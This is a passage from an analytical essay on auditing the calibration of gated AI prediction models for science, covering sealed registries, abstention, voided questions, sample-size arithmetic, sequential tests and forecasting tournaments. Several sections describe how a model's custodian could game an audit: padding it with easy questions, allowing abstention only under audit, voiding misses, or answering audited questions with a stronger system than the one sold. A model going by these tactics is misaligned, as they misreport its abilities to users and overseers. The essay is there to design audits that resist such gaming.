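A custodian that writes its own questions can fill the record with easy predictions. A lopsided base rate sometimes reveals this, but a careful custodian can avoid one. Suppose it seals 450 predictions at 99% about experiments that are bound to work, 450 at 1% about experiments that are bound to fail, and 100 at 50% about experiments it knows nothing about. If half of the last group succeed, the base rate is exactly 50%. The Brier score is 0.025, a tenth of the score for always answering 50%, and both calibration and discrimination look excellent.

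Comparing the gated model with an open model on the same questions reveals the trick. The open model will also get the 900 easy questions right and score about 0.025, so the gated model has no lead over it. The registry should therefore report the average difference from such a baseline next to the raw score.

The fuller remedy is for an outside body to draw the questions at random from all the experiments that a group of laboratories plans to run. Neither the custodian nor its critics, who might favour surprising results, should take part in the draw. The outside body also needs to publish the rule it uses to select questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) uses the term "private evaluators" for organisations that hide some or all of how they test models. With an auditor of that kind, the public would only be trusting one closed organisation instead of another.

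At SciPredict's cost of $830 per question, a set of 200 independent questions would cost $166,000, not including the experiments. Standard questions about whole batches of proteins would be cheaper but would cover a narrower range of science. Laboratories would also have to reveal their plans to the body, and commercial ones may refuse.

### Abstention

Abstaining is sometimes justified, because a gated model's answer could help someone do harm. Forbidding abstention would push custodians to make dangerous predictions, but if the registry ignored abstentions, custodians could skip anything difficult.

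In the example above, the model that abstains on 40 questions is well calibrated on the other 60. If it abstains on the same kinds of question when customers ask, the record fairly represents the product, and customers may prefer a model that abstains when its predictions would be unreliable. The record is misleading if the custodian lets the model abstain in the audit but has it answer everything for customers.

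The custodian should seal abstentions along with the predictions, before the outcomes are known, and publish how often the model abstains in each subject. Approved users could compare those rates with the ones they see in their own work. For the overall score, a sensible rule is to treat an abstention as a forecast of 50%, which gets a Brier score of 0.25. A model with accurate probabilities gains nothing by abstaining, because its expected score for answering is never worse than 0.25.

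Abstaining does help a model that is badly wrong about hard questions. Under this rule, the model scores 0.154 overall if it abstains on the 40, against 0.17 if it answers them all at 90%. That seems right, since abstaining is better than false confidence. Publishing the rates in detail could also show a malicious reader where the custodian thinks the model has dangerous knowledge, so the subject categories would have to be broad.

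### Voided questions and outcomes the custodian records

WorldMonitor, a website that publishes AI forecasts of political and economic events, keeps a public record of its own results. *We Grade Our Own Forecasts* (Habib, 2026), by the site's founder, gives the figures for July. The site had processed 124 forecasts that had come due. It voided 92, mostly because their criteria were too vague to judge, and scored the other 32.

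Habib was unusually frank about a poor record. The article gave the number of voids, said that the forecasts between 40% and 70% were overconfident, and reported that prediction markets had done better on the three questions they shared. It also described the Brier score of 0.202 as modestly better than answering 50% every time. That comparison was still generous because, judging by the published table, about 5 of the 32 events happened, and someone who had given that base rate of 16% every time would have done better, scoring 0.13.

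On 7 October Habib added a correction. An audit had found that the site recorded some outcomes without reading the data that decided them, counted some forecasts more than once, and scored some using a later probability than the one it first published. Habib now calls the figures unreliable. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone made these errors on purpose, and they occurred despite candour about a bad score.

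Sealed and numbered entries would have exposed the changed probabilities and the double counting, but not an outcome that somebody recorded without checking what happened. Someone independent of the custodian has to compare the recorded outcomes with the evidence to catch that.

Repeating a sample of the experiments may be enough to expose false results. Suppose a custodian has recorded 10 of its 20 misses as successes, as in the last row of the table. If an independent laboratory repeats 20 of the 100 experiments, chosen at random, it has about a 90% chance of including at least one of the false results. The check works only if the repeat gives a clear answer, because an honest laboratory may get a different result the second time when a measurement lies close to the threshold.

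Voiding a prediction can have the same effect as hiding a miss. A rule such as "void if the protein cannot be produced" gives whoever decides how hard the laboratory has to try some power over which predictions count. If 11 misses end up void, the model looks calibrated again. The person who decides should not know the prediction, and should publish a reason for every void.

Readers can then work out how much the voids matter by counting them all as events that happened, then all as events that didn't. With WorldMonitor's 92 voids, the share of its forecast events that happened could be anywhere from 4% to 78%. A scientific registry might set a limit on voids in advance, perhaps 10% of questions, above which it publishes the entries but no headline score. The limit would also give question writers a reason to be precise, though precise questions take longer to write and cost more.

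### Who pays

These remedies rely on other people to draw questions, settle outcomes and check samples. If the custodian hires them, it can influence them without giving any instructions. A contract laboratory that hopes to work for the custodian next year may find reasons to void a result the custodian would dislike. Hiding the prediction from the laboratory helps, but its staff could often guess that the custodian hopes its protein works.

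The custodian could pay the whole cost into a fund before the draw. Another organisation would then choose the laboratories and pay them at rates that do not depend on the results, and the custodian could not withdraw the money or end the audit early. Custodians might resist paying for a test that could embarrass them, and smaller ones might not be able to afford it.

Grants or a public body could fund the audit instead, but that would spend public money on checking a private product. Large customers have a direct interest in knowing whether the probabilities are reliable, but they also want to keep their access. Rivals have the money and a motive to fund the audit. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which came partly from a competitor that felt disadvantaged, revealed hidden testing. But rivals will look hardest for faults, so they should pay only if they have no say in which questions the auditing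 body draws.

### A different system for the audit

These rules about sealing, scoring and settling don't stop the custodian from answering the audited questions with something better than the product it sells. It could hire experts, use a stronger model, or run the right model in an unusual way, for example by averaging fifty answers where a customer gets one.

Arena met a version of this problem in April 2025, when Meta's entry for Llama 4 ranked highly. Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. It then added the version Meta had released to the public. Arena now requires a developer that offers early access to a model to confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and removes the model from the ranking if the released version differs.

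That remedy worked because anyone could obtain the released version and compare it. The public has no copy of a gated model to compare. The custodian can register a hash of the weights, along with the prompt, the tools and the number of answers it averages, but a dishonest one could register all this and then use something else. PRML has a similar gap. In a plan on Manifund, Öztürk describes the main remaining technical work as linking a sealed commitment to evidence from the run that produced the result.

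Attested hardware would make it much harder for a custodian to secretly add an expert's opinion to the prompt. If the chip signs the prompt together with the answer, readers who later see the prompt can check whether it contains such an opinion. Until custodians adopt this hardware, anyone willing to lie can still add one, and a registry alone cannot prevent it.

Approved users could at least make it riskier for the custodian to register predictions from a stronger system than the one it gives them. A university laboratory with access could put a few dozen of the registry's questions to the model through its ordinary account and score the answers once the outcomes are known. If the registered predictions scored 0.17 and the laboratory's answers to the same questions scored a worse 0.25, the custodian would have to explain the difference. The laboratory would need the custodian's permission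 to publish the comparison, or a contract that already allowed it. It would also have to ask its questions before the custodian learned which ones the outside body had drawn, because a custodian that recognised them could send them to the stronger system too.

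## How many predictions an audit needs

A complete and honest record can still contain too few predictions to be conclusive. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy asks its staff to put probabilities on what its grants will achieve. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, counted 2,850 of these predictions, of which staff had scored 743 as true or false. Only eight of those scored carried more than 90% confidence, and five came true. Someone who is right 90% of the time would get five or fewer right out of eight in about 4% of cases, so the staff were probably overconfident. But Prieto's method gives a 90% interval from 34% to 83% for the true success rate, which is too wide to show how overconfident they were. A record for a gated biology model could also have too few high-confidence predictions, which are the ones a laboratory is most likely to act on.

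### Checking one stated probability

Suppose a model gives 90% to each of *n* experiments, and let *p* be the true chance of success. Each outcome counts as 1 or 0 and has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). If the outcomes are independent, their average has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed frequency and the true one:

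$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a measured rate of 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points with 100 predictions and 1.5 points with 400. Halving it always takes four times as many predictions.

When planning an audit, the auditor decides how often the test may fail a calibrated model and how often it may pass a miscalibrated one. The conventional limit for the first mistake is 5%. The test's power is its chance of detecting a model that is miscalibrated by a given amount, and a common target is 80%.

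Let *p*₀ be the stated probability and *p*₁ the true frequency. On a bell curve, 5% of results fall more than 1.96 standard errors from the centre, so the auditor fails the model if the observed frequency is at least that far from *p*₀. To catch the error 80% of the time, *p*₁ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that line. The distance between *p*₀ and *p*₁ must therefore cover both stretches, which gives:

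$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

For a stated probability of 90% and a true rate of 85%, the top of the fraction is about 0.89 and the bottom is 0.05, so the audit needs about 316 predictions. It needs 86 if the true rate is 80% and about 1,860 if it is 88%. For a stated probability of 1% and a true rate of 2%, it needs about 980, and although the error is only one percentage point, the true risk is twice the stated risk.

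With 80% power, one in five models with exactly this fault still passes. Increasing the power to 90% raises the number of predictions needed from 316 to about 437.

These numbers are for a single probability level. If only a tenth of a model's predictions are at 90%, the registry has to collect about 3,160 predictions to get 316 at that level. An auditor who tests ten levels separately also has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm about a perfectly calibrated model. Allowing each level a false-alarm rate of only 0.5% reduces that chance to about 5%, but it raises the number of predictions needed at the 90% level from 316 to about 522.

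An audit needs fewer predictions if it pools the confidence levels. The auditor restates each prediction as confidence in the more likely answer, so that a 10% chance of "yes" becomes 90% confidence in "no", and compares the average confidence with the share of right answers. If 600 predictions have an average confidence of 80% and 75% are right, the model is overconfident by five percentage points, with a standard error of at most about 1.8 points. Because opposite errors cancel, a model that is overconfident at 90% and underconfident at 60% could pass this check.

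Medical researchers have worked on the same problem for models that predict how patients will fare. Their rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients who have the event and 100 who do not. *External validation of clinical prediction models* found that even 200 of each can give imprecise estimates, especially of calibration. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* shows this imprecision using a model that predicts which covid-19 patients will deteriorate in hospital. It draws 100 random samples of 100 patients each and generates outcomes from the model's own probabilities, so the model is perfectly calibrated. The 100 calibration curves still scatter widely around the true line. The rule of thumb also requires more predictions when the event is rare. With a base rate of 1%, a registry would need about 10,000 predictions to include 100 events.

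### Failing to find a fault

A short record helps a custodian with a bad model. Suppose that events to which a model assigns a 90% probability happen 85% of the time, and that the registry has 50 such predictions. The test described above would miss the fault about four times in five. When it did, the custodian could truthfully say that a statistical test had found no sign of miscalibration.

To prevent this, the registry can reverse the burden of proof. The auditor names a margin in advance, say five points, and the model passes only if the data rule out a true frequency below 85% or above 95%. A small sample can't rule out either, so the custodian gains by supplying more predictions. If the true frequency is exactly 90%, the model needs about 308 predictions for an 80% chance of passing, or about 1,930 if the margin is two points.

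### Very small risks

Some of the most important claims about a predictor concern events that should almost never happen. Suppose a model judges many procedures to be safe, and its custodian claims that fewer than one in a thousand of them will go wrong. If the true risk is *r*, the chance that *n* independent cases all go well is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*r*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To bound a risk at 0.1% with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about 3,000 cases with no failures.

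One failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 cases, and two raise it to about 6,300. The model also has to be much safer than the bound to have a good chance of meeting it. A model with a true risk of exactly 0.1% gets through 3,000 cases without a failure only 5% of the time, compared with 74% for a model with a true risk of 0.01%.

At SciPredict's cost of $830 per question, writing 3,000 questions would cost about $2.5 million, not including the cost of running experiments. All 3,000 would have to be about the risk at issue.

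### Why a perfect forecaster looks miscalibrated

Many papers on AI summarise calibration in one number, the binned calibration error. It averages the absolute gaps between stated probability and observed frequency in each bin, whereas the calibration part of the Brier score averages the squared gaps. In a short record, the binned calibration error is too high even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. If such a forecaster makes 20 predictions at 75%, exactly 15 come true only about a fifth of the time. Otherwise chance alone produces a gap, and because every gap counts as positive, gaps in different bins can't cancel out.

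For a perfect forecaster with *m* predictions in a bin at probability *p*, the expected gap is about 0.8 times the standard error, or 0.8 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*). The table applies this to a forecaster who uses ten levels, from 5% to 95%, equally often.

| Predictions | Predictions per bin | Expected calibration error of a perfect forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 3.2 points |
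| 5,000 | 500 | 1.4 points |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 0.7 points |

Calibration error depends partly on the number of bins. A reader would probably think a model was mediocre if its record of 200 predictions showed an error of 7 points with ten bins, and using 20 bins would raise that figure to about 10 points. A custodian that preferred a low figure could use a single bin, where most errors cancel, so the registry has to fix the bins before any outcome is known.

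Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 predictions and 15 bins each time, and the measure systematically showed large errors. They found that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, because chance can only widen a gap that is truly zero. When a model is off by 20 points, chance widens the gap about as often as it narrows it. The measure can also be too low, because errors within a bin can cancel. If half the predictions in a bin are at 82% and come true 92% of the time, and the other half are at 98% and come true 88% of the time, the average prediction and the average outcome are both 90%, so the measured error is zero.

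One remedy is to estimate how much of the error is luck and subtract it. For squared gaps, the correction in each bin is *o*(1 − *o*)/(*m* − 1), where *o* is the observed frequency. Take the predictor from the worked example of the Brier score, which had 50 predictions at 90%, of which 40 came true, and 50 at 20%, of which 10 came true. Its raw calibration error was 0.005. The correction is 0.16/49, or about 0.0033, in both bins, which leaves 0.0017. About two thirds of the apparent error is what luck alone would produce. (The Brier score itself needs no such correction, because luck inflates the discrimination term by a matching amount.)

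*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) found that a corrected estimate of this type is more accurate, particularly with many bins or few predictions. Roelofs and colleagues also recommend putting equal numbers of predictions in each bin rather than making the bins equally wide. Their own method uses the largest number of bins for which the observed frequencies still rise with the stated probabilities. It did better than the subtraction on miscalibrated models and worse on perfectly calibrated ones. *V-ECE* (2026) learns a correction to the probabilities from one part of the data and measures how much it improves the predictions in the rest. If there was nothing to correct, the improvement is zero or negative, so this method tends to underestimate calibration error.

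Significance tests with bins have a similar weakness. Medical researchers often use the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares the expected and observed numbers of events in each bin and gives a p-value, the chance of a mismatch at least this large if the model were calibrated. Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, applied it to predictions of credit card defaults in Taiwan. The p-value for a single set of predictions ranged from 0 to 0.91 depending on how they drew the bins, so a researcher could have picked bins that gave either verdict. They propose a test without bins, which fits a curve of observed frequency against stated probability and requires only that the curve never falls. In a standard simulation, it detected miscalibration less often than the old test did, so an auditor with a short record may need the old test, with bins registered beforehand.

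Even a correct measure of calibration error can rank the worse of two forecasters higher when few events happen. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope and is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. One of the five favourites wins, a rate of 20% rather than the predicted 10%, so the better-informed forecaster has the worse calibration. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks them correctly, with 0.0085 for the informed forecaster and 0.0099 for the other.

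### When outcomes rise and fall together

The calculations so far assume that outcomes are independent, but proteins tested in the same batch share a technician, a set of reagents and often a target. If a reagent has degraded, many confident predictions fail at once, and the auditor learns about the reagent rather than the 20 proteins in the batch.

The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures how similar outcomes within a group are. It is 0 if they are no more similar than outcomes from different groups, and 1 if the whole group always succeeds or fails together. The correlation relevant to an audit is the one that remains after accounting for the model's stated probabilities. A model that predicted the bad reagent would have lowered its probabilities for the whole batch, and the misses would not have counted against it.

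In a group of *m* predictions, each outcome is correlated with *m* − 1 others. If each of these correlations is *ρ*, the variance of the average is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, a factor called the design effect. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kish in 1965. Dividing the number of predictions by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent predictions. For groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so 1,000 predictions are equivalent to about 345 independent ones.

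A correlation of 0.1 can easily arise, for example if predictions made at 90% came true 99.5% of the time in half of the batches and 80.5% of the time in the other half. An auditor who looked only at the total would see a calibrated model, but that total would vary by chance much more than the usual formula allows.

Larger batches help very little. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), a paper on asking a language model the same question many times, points out that a group with correlation *ρ* is never worth more than 1/*ρ* independent members. With a correlation of 0.1, one batch is worth at most ten independent predictions, even if it contains a thousand proteins, and fifty batches are worth at most 500. Splitting 1,000 predictions into 200 batches of five, instead of 50 batches of 20, raises their worth from 345 to 714. This weakens the case for standard questions about whole batches of proteins,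 which take little effort to write but may add little information.

A single shared cause can determine most of the outcomes in a record. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of questions about American politics in 2025 that a forecaster answers before the 2024 presidential election. Suppose that the race is even, and that each of 100 events has a 90% chance if one candidate wins and a 10% chance if the other does. An honest forecaster gives every event 50% and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who assumes the first candidate will win gives every event 90%, and scores about 0.09 if that candidate wins and about 0.73 if the other does. The gambler's average of 0.41 is worse than the honest forecaster's score, but on a leaderboard with many entrants, a lucky gambler is likely to come first.

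Fifty predictions about drugs for one target may all depend on whether that target causes the disease. The paper recommends testing forecasters over several separate periods, with a new forecasting date for each, so that one event affects only one period. A scientific registry can also spread its questions over many laboratories, targets and methods, and limit how many predictions depend on any one of them.

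*ForecastBench* (2024), which introduced a widely used test of AI forecasters, treats its questions as independent and notes that this may make its comparisons look more certain than they are. The paper cites the variety of its questions as a partial defence. This is reasonable for questions about wars, share prices and the weather, but a biology registry would cover a much narrower range.

### Testing as results arrive

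Outcomes reach a registry one at a time, and anyone can recompute the score after each. But the usual tests assume that the auditor fixed the number of predictions in advance, so a critic who tests every week and publishes the first significant result will flag too many honest models as dishonest.

Henzi and Ziegel (2021) measured this effect in a simulation in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*. They compared two equally good forecasters over 600 predictions, using an ordinary test with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The rate rose to 12% when the user could also stop after 150, 300 or 450 predictions if the result was significant.

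Their solution uses e-values, which measure evidence as the winnings from a bet. Suppose a model repeatedly assigns a probability of 90%, and a sceptic thinks the true probability is 80%. The sceptic starts with a stake of 1. After each outcome, the stake is multiplied by the probability the sceptic gave that outcome, divided by the probability the model gave it. A hit multiplies the stake by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, and a miss multiplies it by 0.2/0.1, or 2.

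If the model is right, the expected multiplier is 0.9 × (0.8/0.9) + 0.1 × (0.2/0.1) = 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. The bet is therefore fair, and no rule for when to quit can raise the expected stake above 1. Suppose the sceptic quits as soon as the stake reaches 20. If this happened in more than one in 20 attempts, the expected stake would exceed 1, which is impossible. So if the model is calibrated, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, even if the sceptic checks after every prediction for ten years. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) credits this result to Ville (1939).

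If the truth is 80%, the stake grows by about 4.5% per prediction in the long run and reaches 20 after roughly 67 predictions. Because luck can make it grow more slowly, the sceptic needs a little over 100 predictions for an 80% chance of reaching 20. A conventional test that looks only for overconfidence needs 69 for the same power, provided that nobody looks at the results early. The sceptic needs the extra predictions to be able to look at any time. A very bad model, whose 90% predictions come true only 60% of the time, is detectable after about 15.

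The sceptic also has to choose a good bet. If the true rate is 85%, the bet on 80% takes almost 800 predictions to reach 20, while a bet on 85% takes about 245. The sceptic may change the bet at any time, as long as each bet is fixed before its outcome is known. Henzi and colleagues' version of the Hosmer–Lemeshow test uses earlier outcomes to estimate the calibration curve and set the next bet, so nobody has to guess in advance how the model errs. A sceptic who does not know whether the model is overconfident or underconfident can split the stake between two opposite bets, because the average of two e-values is also an e-value.

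Three groups of methods test different properties of a record. Henzi and Ziegel use a proper scoring rule to test whether one forecaster is at least as good as another at every point in time. Rejecting this hypothesis shows only that the second forecaster was better at some point, so the test is most useful for checking a new model against an established baseline.

Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, test calibration alone, for forecasts of quantities such as temperature or rainfall. If the forecasts are calibrated, the result should fall below the forecast's 10% mark a tenth of the time, below its 20% mark a fifth of the time, and so on. Arnold and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster who plans to check a new model after a year. If the model runs too warm for six months and too cold for the next six, the errors may cancel and the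 final test may find nothing. A test that runs all year can catch the first error while it lasts. A registry could use such a test on a model that predicts how tightly a protein binds, rather than whether its binding strength passes a threshold.

In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Choe and Ramdas (2021) give a method for judging which of two forecasters has been better on average so far. It produces a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that with 95% probability contains the true average difference in score at every moment, so a reader can stop at any point and still trust the interval. The method requires the score to have upper and lower limits, as the Brier score does, but makes no assumptions about how the outcomes arise.

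Choe and Ramdas tried it on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with Las Vegas betting odds. The odds were better on average, but it took about 10,000 games for the interval to settle on that side of zero. A scientific registry will probably never have 10,000 questions of one type, so it could not tell which of two predictors this close is better.

When experiments are slow, a sceptic who stops a sequential test today still has bets open on unsettled predictions, and those could still bring the stake down. Henzi and Ziegel set a higher threshold, which guarantees that the stake stays above 20 however the open bets turn out. In their simulations, delays made the test weaker. The registry should also feed outcomes into the test in an order it fixed beforehand. Failing drug trials often stop early, so a record that counted results as they came in would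 contain too many failures at first, and a calibrated model would look overconfident.

Correlated outcomes also make the calculation unreliable. If 20 proteins fail because of one bad reagent, doubling the stake for each failure makes one accident look like overwhelming evidence. The sceptic can avoid this by averaging the multipliers within each batch and multiplying only across batches, but this takes more predictions. With the same bet on 80%, the stake would need about 30 batches of 20 predictions to reach 20, or 600 predictions instead of 67, although a bolder bet would need fewer.

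An update to the model may also change its calibration. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents PITMonitor, a sequential test that raises an alarm when this happens. An auditor could use it to decide when to stop pooling predictions from different versions, but it could not replace the main test because it doesn't detect overconfidence that has been constant from the start.

### FutureEval

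The forecasting website Metaculus runs FutureEval, a regular tournament for AI forecasters. The spring 2026 round shows how much a competent organiser can learn from a few hundred questions. Between January and April, 173 bots answered 327 questions on subjects from elections to the price of petrol. Metaculus annulled 30 questions, which left 297. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of these, which Metaculus chose at random within some scheduling constraints. Neither side could see the other's forecasts.

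Metaculus combined the ten best bots into one team and the ten professionals into another. To avoid rewarding luck, it chose the bots by their scores on questions the professionals had not answered. The score for each yes-or-no question was 100 times the natural logarithm of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome divided by the professional team's, so a negative score means the professionals did better.

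The bot team's average was −1.25, meaning it typically gave the actual outcome about 1% less probability, in relative terms, than the professionals did. The 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team may have been slightly better. Metaculus rightly warns that this is not the same as a tie.

The width of the interval implies that scores varied from question to question with a standard deviation of about 18 points. With that much variation, 99 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about five points. Detecting a gap of 1.25 would take about 1,650 shared questions, or nearly 17 tournaments of this size, and the bots would have changed greatly by then. Large gaps need far fewer questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team averaged −20.03 over 93 questions, with an interval from −28.63 to −11.41. That interval is entirely below zero, so 93 questions were enough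 to show that the bots had lost.

Metaculus would have reached a different verdict in 2026 if it had counted wins instead of using the average. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, and a split that uneven would have had about a one in a hundred chance of arising by luck, so a count of wins would have made them clear winners. But the bots won many of their questions by larger margins. The average is the better measure here because it reflects how much better each forecast was.

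Metaculus could not rank the best bots either. The top ten averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points on a scale that compares each bot with all the others, and their intervals were about 8.5 points wide. Two bots with averages good enough for the top five finished 21st and 41st, because they had answered only 137 and 51 questions and the ranking uses total points. Metaculus also surveyed the bots' makers to find out what had worked. Of the 33 features it tested, four had p-values below 0.05, but none remained significant after it corrected for the number of tests.

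Overlapping intervals exaggerate how hard it is to rank forecasters. When two forecasters answer the same questions, both tend to do badly on the hard ones, and subtracting one score from the other removes much of that shared variation. *ForecastBench* therefore compares models question by question. If two models' scores have a correlation of 0.9, comparing them on shared questions takes a tenth as many questions per model as comparing them on separate sets. A registry gets this benefit if its baselines answer every question the gated model answers.

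An audit needs fewer predictions when the baseline is easy to beat. The predictor in the worked example has a Brier score of 0.165, so about 87 predictions would show that it beats a forecaster who always says 50%. Showing that a predictor beats a good open model by 0.01 would take about 785 predictions, if the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions.

In July 2026, the organisation behind ForecastBench drew a bolder conclusion from inconclusive data in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which compares AI systems with people who have outstanding records in forecasting contests. For the leading systems, the p-values for a difference ranged from 0.14 to 0.41, which does not establish that the superforecasters are better or that the two are equal. The comparison also relied on a statistical extrapolation, because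 the superforecasters had last made predictions in 2024. The organisation acknowledges the wide overlap between the intervals and the age of the human forecasts, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn. To claim parity with human specialists, a registry would first have to set a margin for what counts as equal, just as it would need a margin to claim good calibration.

### Numbers for common claims

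A registry with several hundred predictions can reveal serious overconfidence and show that a model predicts better than a simple baseline. With a few thousand, auditors can check whether a probability the model often assigns matches how often those events happen, to within two percentage points. Almost no registry that has to pay for its experiments can include enough predictions to test claims about one-in-a-thousand risks.

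The figures below are for independent predictions. If predictions come in batches of 20 with a correlation of 0.1 within each batch, fixed-size tests need about 2.9 times as many. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the tests have a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, and each figure counts only predictions at the probability level being tested.

| Claim | Basis | Predictions needed |
|---|---|---|
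| Things given 90% happen only 80% of the time | Fixed-size test | 86 |
| The same, with a check after every result | Stake reaches 20 | Roughly 67 at the average rate of growth; just over 100 for 80% power |
| The model beats always answering 50% | Brier scores of 0.165 and 0.25 | 87 |
| Things given 90% happen between 85% and 95% of the time | Test with a five-point margin | 308 |
| Things given 90% happen only 85% of the time | Fixed-size test | 316 |
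| The model beats an open model by 0.01 on the Brier score | Shared questions, differences varying by 0.1 | 785 |
| Things given 1% happen 2% of the time | Fixed-size test | 980 |
| One team trails another by 1.25 points, as in FutureEval | Shared questions | 1,650 |
| Things given 90% happen between 88% and 92% of the time | Test with a two-point margin | 1,930 |
| A risk is below 1% | 95% confidence, no occurrence | 300 |
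| A risk is below 0.1% | 95% confidence, no occurrence | 3,000 |
| Things given 0.1% happen 0.2% of the time | Fixed-size test | 9,900 |

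## Which sciences settle predictions quickly enough

An audit is useful to a laboratory only if it ends while the laboratory is still using the model. Custodians replace versions quickly, so the auditor has little time to collect enough independent outcomes for the version under test.

OpenAI released the first GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026. *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (OpenAI, 2026) describes its successor, released in June, which draws on GPT-5.5's skill at coding and using tools. In September, OpenAI promised eligible organisations each new model on release. On 30 October it published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (OpenAI, 2026), the safety document for the next version. That makes two new versions in 197 days, an average of one every 14 weeks, and the first GPT-Rosalind was the newest for less than 11 weeks.

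An audit result for an old version is still useful if that version stays in service, as one does in OpenAI's Discovery tier, but it may not hold for the next version. In the June announcement, OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-5.5 on accuracy (for instance, 27.5% against 25.1% on a medicinal chemistry test) and on the number of tokens used, but did not mention calibration.

Suppose each version of the predictor is replaced after *L* weeks, each question takes *T* weeks to settle, and the registry adds *r* questions a week from the day of release. When the next version arrives, *r* × (*L* − *T*) questions have settled. If *L* is 14 and *T* is 4, then 32 questions a week produce 320 outcomes, about the number needed to notice that predictions given 90% probability come true only 85% of the time. If *T* is 12, it takes 160 questions a week to produce as many outcomes, and if *T* is 14 or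 more, no questions settle before the next version arrives.

Sealing every prediction on release day helps if the laboratories can run that many experiments at once. All the outcomes then arrive after *T* weeks, and users have the remaining *L* − *T* weeks to act on the result.

### Weather, world events and computer experiments

Weather is the easiest case, because a forecast of rain for tomorrow settles tomorrow, when a weather station records whether it rained. With daily forecasts for 100 stations, 36,500 settle in a year. Far fewer are independent, because one front brings rain to many stations. If outcomes on the same day had a correlation of 0.3 after allowing for the forecasts, the 100 stations would provide the equivalent of about 3.3 independent predictions a day, or about 320 in 14 weeks. An auditor could therefore learn a good deal about a weather model within the life of one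 version, though hardly anyone wants to restrict weather models for safety reasons.

Questions about world events take days to months to settle. In the spring round of FutureEval, Metaculus settled them at a rate of roughly 900 a year. AI forecasters have also become very good at such questions. The July claim that they had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench rested on inconclusive data, but results from the Metaculus Cup, which people and bots enter together, also suggest parity. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that an AI agent from the company Preseen came third in the spring Cup. On 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, and a bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of the best human with 621.

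A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. The change of mind deserves some weight, although de Neufville works with Preseen. De Neufville also calls these results closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head contests, and finds the agents sometimes overconfident in their reasoning. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, is less cautious and says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised ones.

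This happened within about a year, and observers could follow it because the questions settled in weeks. An audit that began in August 2025 and took twelve months to produce its first outcomes would have evaluated forecasters that nobody was still using.

Scientists often want an answer to a conditional question, such as what will happen to a tumour if they block a certain protein. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and Alexander reports that it is preparing a new test. Conditional questions about world events are also hard to settle, because a prediction can't be scored if its condition doesn't come true. If a registry holds 400 such predictions and a quarter of the conditions come true, only 100 can be scored. A laboratory can make the condition come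 true by running the experiment, so in this respect a biology model is easier to audit than a political one.

The institute is also trying forecasts in Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, where everything settles quickly. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on as often as they like, so they can observe how often each outcome follows from the same position, which is impossible for an election. The drawback is that the forecasts concern a game rather than real events.

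Researchers can repeat machine-learning experiments in the same way. A graphics processor can often show within an hour or two whether a small model trained by one method beats the same model trained by another, and a program reads off the result. Eight processors on two-hour runs would settle 672 questions a week. But the custodian has processors too, and 500 small runs cost a large AI company next to nothing, so it could do them all before sealing its predictions. The auditor would have to withhold something the experiment depends on, such as the training data, until the custodian had sealed its predictions.

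### Protein and cell assays

The natural questions for GPT-Rosalind are about proteins and cells. Measuring whether a new protein binds to its target may take only a day, but a laboratory first has to obtain the DNA and produce the protein. The whole process usually takes a few weeks, well within 14 weeks.

Many more such experiments are now available. Anthropic and Adaptyv, a company with an automated protein laboratory, planned five weekly challenges between 28 September and 31 October 2026 for Adaptyv's *Protein Design Competition*. Adaptyv would make and measure more than 5,000 of the designs and publish all the results. The sponsors valued the laboratory work at over $1 million, or roughly $200 per design, with another company providing the DNA. Writing one SciPredict question cost about four times as much as the laboratory work for one design.

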